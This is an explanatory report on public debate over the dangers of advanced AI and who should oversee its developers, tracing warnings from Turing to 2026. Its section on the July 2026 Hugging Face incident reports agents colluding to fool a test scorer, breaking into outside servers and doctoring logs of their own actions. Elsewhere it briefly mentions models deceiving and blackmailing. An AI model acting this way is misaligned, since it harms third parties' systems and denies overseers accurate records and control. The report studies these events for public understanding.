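# What prominent figures say about the dangers of advanced AI, and the dispute over outside oversight

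## What is the dispute about, and who takes part in it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally takes human thought, such as programming, drafting a contract or reading a medical scan. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, build today's most capable systems. People in the field call them frontier companies and their best systems frontier models. Many of the models now work as agents, which receive a goal and take a long series of steps on a computer without a person approving each one.

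Technologists, scientists and politicians disagree about how much harm advanced AI systems could do as they improve. They also disagree about who outside AI companies should be able to inspect, correct or stop the companies' work.

### Five terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of such systems, told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington state, that the field is trying to build superintelligence and that "we don't know how to do that safely". But Fabro Steibel, a researcher at the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, regards superintelligence as still fiction, according to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026).

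Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known failure in which an agent in a boat-racing video game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. The designers wanted it to race, but the scoring rewarded collecting targets. Engineers call this reward hacking.

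Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build more capable AI. It is partial when a company's current model writes some of the code that trains the next one, and full when no human takes part. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the partial kind is starting to happen across the industry, including at his own company. He worries that each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next, while the people who study the risks do not speed up at the same rate.

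Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Amodei's example is a group of agents that takes over and holds computers across the internet, so that switching off any one machine achieves little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped produce, counts a situation as loss of control only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues for a wider view, in which people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no machine gains control.

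External oversight is any check on a developer by people it does not employ or command. In banking, for example, government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Oversight can also lack legal force. For instance, companies can refuse requests from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The Decoder reported that METR has asked companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

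### Two questions that people run together

How dangerous advanced AI is and who should be able to check its makers are different kinds of question. The first is a matter of fact and forecast, though nobody can measure the danger directly. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, such as criminals using AI for fraud or cyberattacks; malfunctions, including loss of control; and effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment testing at Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade above 10%, Exame reported. Such estimates are personal judgements, and outsiders cannot check them against a record of past cases.

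Who should check advanced AI is a political question. Even someone who knew the exact odds of disaster would have to choose between trusting the companies, a national regulator, a group of governments or a private inspector, and decide what happens when a fault is found.

Timing links the two questions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. A person who expects disaster soon will accept clumsier rules. But the link is loose, and you can't predict much about whom someone would put in charge from what they fear.

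Dario Amodei is one of the most worried company heads and calls on governments to impose inspections, yet he told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* includes the exchange. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long doubted that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence, but in May 2023 he asked a US Senate subcommittee for safety reviews before wide release, modeled on drug approval.

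| Person | How dangerous is advanced AI? | Who should check its makers? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Potentially catastrophic, and soon, unless developers slow down | Inspectors inside each company, and joint oversight by several democracies; he is wary of any one government |
| Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta | Fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown | No central authority: he calls "capture and centralized control" the biggest danger |
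| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Doubts that current methods lead to human-level AI; worries about harm from systems already in use | A public agency that reviews products before wide release |
| Donald Trump, US president | Stresses the importance of beating China | US intelligence agencies, which screen models before release if developers agree |

LeCun and Trump both resist strict rules, but for very different reasons. LeCun fears that a few companies will control what everyone reads and hears, while Trump does not want to lose the race to develop AI. An argument that persuades one of them may well not persuade the other.

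Some critics think even this division concedes too much, because it assumes that companies will build the technology. The Obsolete article argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build it at all. The article was prompted by a quarrel in November 2026, after Axios reported that some people inside Anthropic thought superintelligent systems should eventually take over some decisions from humans. Amodei called the suggestion that he held this view absurd and wrote that AI must stay under "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

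### Who takes part

The heads of the frontier companies get the most attention. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk compete for the same customers, but in September 2026 all three said that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They are the only people on this list who can decide what their companies train and when to release it.

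Chip makers and open-weight firms have a different stake. Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, sells the processors on which most large models run. Open-weight firms publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, run and alter, so a rule that assumes one company controls each model fits them badly.

Academic scientists make many of the arguments on every side. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs the international safety report. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent sceptic of such forecasts.

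Employees know what happens inside the companies but have less freedom to talk about it. Some speak while still in their jobs, as Hubinger did, and others resign first. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that companies are racing towards a superintelligence that can improve itself.

Politicians decide whether any of this becomes law. Religious and cultural figures don't run AI labs or pass laws, but they reach people who will never read a technical report. Pope Leo XIV described AI as a challenge to human dignity within days of his election in May 2025.

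In this dispute, "elite" means people whose words get wide coverage or who control decisions, whether or not they are right. Coxon, for example, had little public profile until his resignation made the news. An official who can delay a model's release is also part of the elite, even if they never give an interview.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Much of what these people have said since the summer of 2026 refers to a break-in that July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large online library of AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to.

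OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the fullest outside account and reconstructs the week from July 7 to July 13.

OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, using fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

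The agents were supposed to work alone, but some that were stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave notes in a storage system that OpenAI's agents shared. The notes grew into a message board, where about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files over five days.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text shows that the agents had concluded from the published description of the test that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So hundreds of them worked together to fool the scorer. One agent handed out assignments. Others recruited agents that had little working budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would teach the rest something.

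The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of July 11 agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 took part in all. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their task. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, and another agent then posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

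All of this effort was pointless even given the agents' own goals, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent got its flag.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. The agents meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An OpenAI security alert caught unusual activity on July 19, and the company made its role public on July 21. OpenAI could have known sooner, because one of its teams had seen agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs.

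Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags, so this explanation fits better than early press accounts that they were stealing the answers to their test. The investigators also found that at least 20% of the agents in their sample showed interest in doctoring the records of their own actions, and that about 7% had managed it in small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

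Wijk and colleagues had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 full transcripts, so their broad numbers look solid. Their findings about motive are less certain. Three people with six days on site could not read that much text, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack, and they wrote that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. They also could not question the unreleased model that did most of the damage. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the seven questions in scope and could remove non-public information. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators disclosed all this themselves. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models, and they said OpenAI had been forthcoming and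 had twice invited them back to see more data.

People who accept the same facts interpret them very differently. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra went much further and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quoted this remark, which she offered as her own opinion, separate from the joint report.

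What happened in July was not a loss of control by the strict definition in the international safety report, because people shut the agents out and the damage was small. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt, but he is alarmed by the prospect of more capable agents behaving the same way, which he thinks could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. The July evidence is relevant to only half of that forecast, because it shows how these agents behaved when they were stuck but not how quickly their successors will become able to do worse.

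## How did warnings about superintelligence become a public cause before 2026?

People described machines escaping human control long before anyone could build agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies modern computing, did so on BBC radio in 1951. That year, another broadcaster told listeners they could count the working electronic computers on one hand.

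### Turing, Good and Joy

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that people could build thinking machines, and expected the machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. They would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a separate talk on May 15, he considered switching off the power at strategic moments, but thought people would feel humbled as a species even if that worked. He called the danger remote and did not ask for a law or research programme.

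Few people heard Turing's May 1951 talk on the BBC's highbrow Third Programme. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the audience for a typical talk on the network at around 90,000 and found only one review of Turing's. The reviewer said the idea of a thinking machine did not frighten him, but he objected to it as a misuse of the word "think". Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, had assured listeners that a computer carries out its instructions blindly. Turing answered that people can give a machine orders without knowing what the consequences will be, which is still the core of the alignment problem.

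Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made an argument out of the worry. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces a version of it to 1959. The famous version comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
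2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

By definition, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Whether that leads to an explosion depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. Suppose each machine works 1.5 times as fast as its designer, and each improvement takes 1.2 times as much work as the last. Each generation then takes 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, of the time the previous one took. If the first takes a year, the whole endless series takes 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 years, unless a physical limit gets in the way. If each improvement instead takes twice as much work as the last, the ratio is 2/1.5, or about 1.33, and progress slows down.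 Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen and gave no such numbers. Amodei worries that each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next, which happens only if the ratio is below one.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He wanted the machine built soon, although people now quote this conclusion as a warning. He opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." By 1998, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction" and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, according to a note quoted in James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013).

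Magazine readers in the 1960s heard more about computers taking jobs than about superintelligence. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, grouped popular fears about computers into three kinds. He dismissed the first, mass unemployment, then turned to the fear that computers would become clever enough to leave most people in a humiliating, inferior position.

Bill Joy brought the danger to a much larger audience in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in Wired magazine (Joy, 2000). He was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Joy wrote that a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had convinced him that intelligent robots might arrive in his lifetime. He expected computers to be powerful enough for them by about 2030.

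Joy warned about superintelligence as part of a wider danger from robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the building of machines at the scale of molecules), because products of all three might copy themselves. A self-copying machine or germ can keep spreading after a single accident, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected small groups to be able to use these technologies, because they would need little besides knowledge, while nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities. For robots, he borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's argument that superior machines would compete with people for energy and materials until people could no longer afford to live.

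Joy asked for "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous lines of research. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. He also wanted scientists to swear an ethical oath and report violations, even if they suffered badly for it. He foresaw that companies would object to opening their trade secrets to inspectors.

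Joy's best precedent for relinquishing a technology was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. But that decision didn't require giving up a profitable industry, and Joy admitted that his three technologies did not divide neatly into commercial and military uses. Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. No one gave up the technologies, and for the next decade the subject was discussed mainly in small research groups and online forums.

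### Bostrom's book and its famous readers

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument back to a wide public in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, which is largely about Good's condition that the machine be docile. Bostrom argued that a system could be extremely capable without having good goals, and could even have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. He also argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and to stop people from changing the goal. A system that understood its situation might therefore behave well while it was weak, and people would mistake this for success.

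Bostrom wanted researchers to solve the control problem before anyone built a superintelligence, and he wanted any superintelligence to serve all of humanity, but he did not ask for a ban. His argument works better as a reason not to assume that intelligence makes a machine safe than as a forecast, because he reasoned about an imagined agent with a fixed goal, years before companies trained chatbots on human writing. Still, the agents in the Hugging Face incident seized resources to complete a narrow task, much as he predicted, though people could still shut them out.

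Famous people soon brought the warning to a much wider audience than the book could reach. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote in the Independent, with Stuart Russell and two other physicists, that too little serious research on the dangers was under way. That December he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developers were "summoning the demon", and that he increasingly favoured national or international regulatory oversight. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a milder warning on Reddit in January 2015. He said that machines would first do many jobs for people, which could be good, but would become a concern a few decades later,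 and that he could not understand why some people were unconcerned.

These men made the subject respectable, though they had no new evidence and did not train AI systems themselves. Musk also paid for research, giving $10 million in January 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute had just published an open letter, signed by both Hawking and Musk, asking for research to make AI reliable and beneficial.

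Fear of superintelligence also led people to build AI companies. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A week later he called on governments to regulate it. In December he, Musk and others founded OpenAI, reasoning that people who took the danger seriously should help build the technology.

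### Musk against Zuckerberg, 2017

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He said it was one of the rare cases where regulation should come before the harm, because waiting until something bad had happened, as governments usually do, would be too late. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, had spent his time in office cutting regulations and was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk answered that a public agency should first learn what was going on in the field and then write rules.

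Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, responded about a week later, when a viewer of his live video asked about Musk's fears. He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called such talk "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI was already helping doctors diagnose disease and that self-driving cars would save lives, so slowing the work down would lead to more deaths. Musk wrote on Twitter that he had discussed the matter with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

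Musk and Zuckerberg were talking about different kinds of machines. Zuckerberg's examples were narrow systems that do one job, and we can infer little from their benefits about a machine that outthinks people at everything. Musk had no such machine to show the governors and could only ask them to trust his forecast. His request for an agency that would first gather information was modest, and it might have answered Ducey's objection. The press remembered the insult, and the exchange led to no law.

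### The pause letter and Hinton's resignation

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let ordinary people try a capable AI system. It released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Within days, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

The letter's signatories asked four questions, about propaganda, the loss of jobs, the building of minds that might replace us, and "loss of control of our civilization". They wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." OpenAI had said that labs might at some point need independent review before training future systems, and the signatories quoted this remark and replied, "That point is now." They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies refused.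 During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. Their other demands included new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on March 29, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus also signed. The Decoder noted three researchers from DeepMind but nobody from OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute has since recorded 31,810 signatures.

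No frontier company paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk had already registered an AI company, xAI, and he announced it that July, before the six months were up. Some critics of the industry also objected to the letter. Its first footnote cited a paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who replied that talk of imagined future minds was distracting people from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and building biased systems.

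The demand for a six-month pause also had weaknesses. Six months is a short time to write safety rules and set up auditors for a new technology, and the signatories asked for proof of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" without saying what test would provide it. Any company that paused alone would have lost ground to the rest, so each had a reason to wait for the others.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, had not signed. He had spent a decade at Google and did not want to criticise his employer in public while he worked there. On May 1 the New York Times reported that he had resigned so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Hinton said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He feared a flood of fake images and text, job losses, people using AI for bad ends, and systems that might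 escape control. He argued that companies should not make the models much larger until they knew whether they could control them. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly.

Hinton's change of mind was better evidence than most celebrity warnings, because he had helped develop the technology and was revising his own earlier forecast. But his new view was also a forecast, and researchers with similar credentials, such as Yann LeCun, disagreed with him.

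### Altman's licence and the one-sentence statement

Two weeks later Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. When Republican senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which reforms they would make, Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). The agency could withdraw licences and would enforce safety standards. Altman also asked for independent audits and tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* adds that he wanted the United States to act first but thought effective rules would have to be global.

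Pillsbury, a law firm, listed Democrats and a Republican, Lindsey Graham, among the senators who supported the proposed federal AI agency. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, praised Altman to reporters as "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. IBM's witness opposed an agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. TribLive's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and Congress did not create the agency.

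On May 30 Altman signed a much starker warning. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he, Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei also signed. The organisers' post *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that Meta's executives had not.

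| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | Extinction |
| Demand | A six-month halt to training above GPT-4, outside audits, new regulators | That the world treat the risk as a priority |
| Well-known signatories | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, Russell, Marcus | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
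| Notable absences | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Meta's executives |
| Result | No frontier company paused | Wide coverage, but no company had to change anything |

The organisers kept the statement to one succinct sentence because people found it hard to voice their worst fears about AI, and they thought brevity might open up discussion, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). People could also sign it without agreeing on a remedy or on how extinction would come about. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave several possible routes, including people using AI to make biological weapons, according to Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. Someone who thought Bostrom's scheming machine far-fetched could therefore sign out of concern about terrorists using such weapons.

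Joy had written in 2000 that there was no profit in publicising the dangers. By 2023 people selling the technology were publicising them, and *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. Marketing does not easily explain the whole statement, since Hinton and Bengio had no frontier product to sell. The company heads could sign it without committing to anything, whereas following the pause letter would have stopped their work.

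About a week after the statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety for that autumn. The statement probably helped, but it was not the only cause, since he had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

### Opportunity and the race with China

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published the best-known reply, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on June 6, 2023. He argued that AI would give every child a tutor and every scientist an assistant, and would make economies grow faster. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill people "a category error". In his view, evolution gave living things a drive to survive, but AI has no desires because it is math and code that people own and control.

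He divided those who warned of disaster into sincere believers and businesspeople who hoped regulation would shield them from competitors. He demanded that large companies and start-ups be free to build as fast as they could, without any government-protected cartel, and that open-weight models spread freely. He wrote that the gravest risk was that China would dominate AI and use it for authoritarian control.

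Andreessen was right that a machine does not need to fear death just because animals do, but Bostrom's argument never relied on a survival instinct. A program with a task has a reason to keep running until the task is done, whether or not it is alive, and OpenAI's boat-racing agent pursued the wrong target without wanting anything in the human sense. Andreessen's case for the benefits of AI is stronger. If he is right about them, delay would do real harm, but the benefits don't show how likely a disaster is.

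Over the next two years, US politics moved in his direction. California's governor vetoed a state AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In January 2025, Donald Trump returned to office, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed almost as well as the best American ones, which made the US lead over China look small.

JD Vance, Trump's vice president, set out the new position in Paris on February 11, 2025, at the successor to Sunak's summit, which the French hosts had renamed the AI Action Summit. Vance said he had come to talk not about AI safety but about "AI opportunity", and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Like Andreessen, he said people should ask who would benefit when a large established company requests safety rules. He did allow that some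 safety concerns remained.

Vance said little in the speech about whether superintelligence could escape control, so he did not answer Hinton or Bengio. He was arguing about what governments should prioritize. He presented the main dangers as missed growth, censorship and dependence on authoritarian suppliers, and a licensing agency looks like an obstacle to solving those problems.

The discussion had moved a long way by the time Altman returned to the Senate that May. The hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race", and Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, asked what would happen if the United States copied Europe and made companies get approval in advance. Altman said that would be "disastrous". He asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch", because he could not see how companies would comply with 50 different sets of state rules. When another senator asked whether a federal standards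 body should set standards for AI, Altman said they could help but he did not think the industry needed them.

Altman's 2023 and 2025 positions differ partly because in 2023 he proposed licences only for the most powerful models, whereas in 2025 Cruz was describing something broad and heavy-handed. But a licence that an agency can refuse is a form of advance approval, and Altman did not renew his request for one at the 2025 hearing. The change was also gradual. Within ten days of his 2023 testimony, he told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law, and then said it had no plans to leave.

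### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which was shorter than its 2023 appeal and demanded more. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would have no time limit and would not cover AI tools for particular uses, such as medicine. The requirement of public support was new, and it would let the public refuse the technology even if every scientist agreed it was safe.

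AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak were familiar names, but most of the others had little to do with computing. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. The list in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also includes Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

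The signatories had different reasons. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and earn fortunes from advertising, which AI could do without being superintelligent. The organisers accommodated these differences in a preamble that lists economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, national security and, last, extinction, which had been the only subject of the 2023 statement.

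The breadth of the coalition made the statement harder to dismiss as the cause of one political camp or a few technologists, but it also hid disagreement over what the signatories were asking for. Russell said of the proposal, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Yet the text uses the word "prohibition", and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a ban. The definition of superintelligence also varied. The statement's preamble describes systems that beat all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most" tasks, which a much less capable system could satisfy. Neither document names a body that would decide when scientists had reached consensus or the public had agreed.

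The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used this to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that figure, because people can reject unregulated development and still want superintelligence developed under regulation. The 64% figure fits the statement much better, though the institute is a campaign group that commissioned the poll and published it to support its own demand.

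The petition kept gaining signatures after launch day, and the Future of Life Institute soon reported almost 65,000, including some from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The heads of those companies did not sign. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not include a call to stop development. No government had adopted the prohibition by the end of 2025.

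## What do the heads of the leading AI companies say about the danger now?

By the end of November 2026, two of the company heads who had not signed the call to prohibit superintelligence were asking for other restrictions. Dario Amodei wanted a law that would let regulators block dangerous models, and Sam Altman wanted limits on how far superintelligence could exceed people. Both meant to keep building more capable AI.

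### Amodei asks for more as the evidence changes

Amodei published four long essays on the subject in 2026. The first, released on January 26, ran to 38 pages, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country around 2027 and work much faster than everyone else. The country stands for millions of copies of a single AI model running in a data centre. He thought such a model could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

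He wrote that a national security adviser would have five worries about that country. Its people might have hostile goals of their own. Terrorists might hire them, or a dictator might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put everyone else out of work, and rapid change might disrupt society in unexpected ways.

Amodei rejected both the view that AI cannot turn on its makers and the view that it inevitably will. Some people hold the first view because developers train AI to follow instructions. He answered that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat, and that training a model is more like growing something than building it. People who hold the second view argue, for reasons close to Nick Bostrom's, that a model trained on a huge variety of tasks will learn to seek power everywhere, because gaining power helps with most of them. Amodei said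 they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He said they assume that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

Amodei's own fear rests on fewer assumptions. Models develop strange behaviours that nobody predicts. Some will be persistent and some will be destructive, and a very capable model with a behaviour that was both could do enormous harm. It might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. This argument is stronger than the one for inevitable disaster because it doesn't depend on any single theory of how AI goes wrong. But it gives little indication of how likely the harm is, and Amodei claimed only that the risk was real.

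In January he wanted governments to pass limited rules and keep watching. He thought they might one day have to do much more, but only if there was "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than existed then. In his later essays, he describes such evidence emerging.

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure, and proved that AI models now matter to national strategy. Until then he had mostly supported laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, because he feared that lawmakers who wrote detailed rules too early would guess wrong. He had learned from Anthropic's own safety policy that a company can spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that turn out to matter very little, while missing some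 of the biggest risks. He now wanted an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a model's release. He added that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than an aeroplane, and that governments might then need tougher measures.

Three months later, in a September essay, Amodei wrote that having regulators check finished models would no longer be enough and that companies would have to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so he thought every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own.

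The evidence for the Hugging Face attack is much better than the evidence for the speed-up. Outside investigators read the agents' messages, whereas claims about faster progress rest largely on what companies report about themselves. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic said in June that its Claude models were writing most of the code merged into its codebase. That is a big change in how programmers work. But programming is only one part of AI research, so a model that writes most of the code may speed up the research as a whole by much less than its share of the code suggests.

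Amodei also explained why he supports slowing down now but did not support the 2023 pause letter. The idea "made little sense back then", he wrote, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

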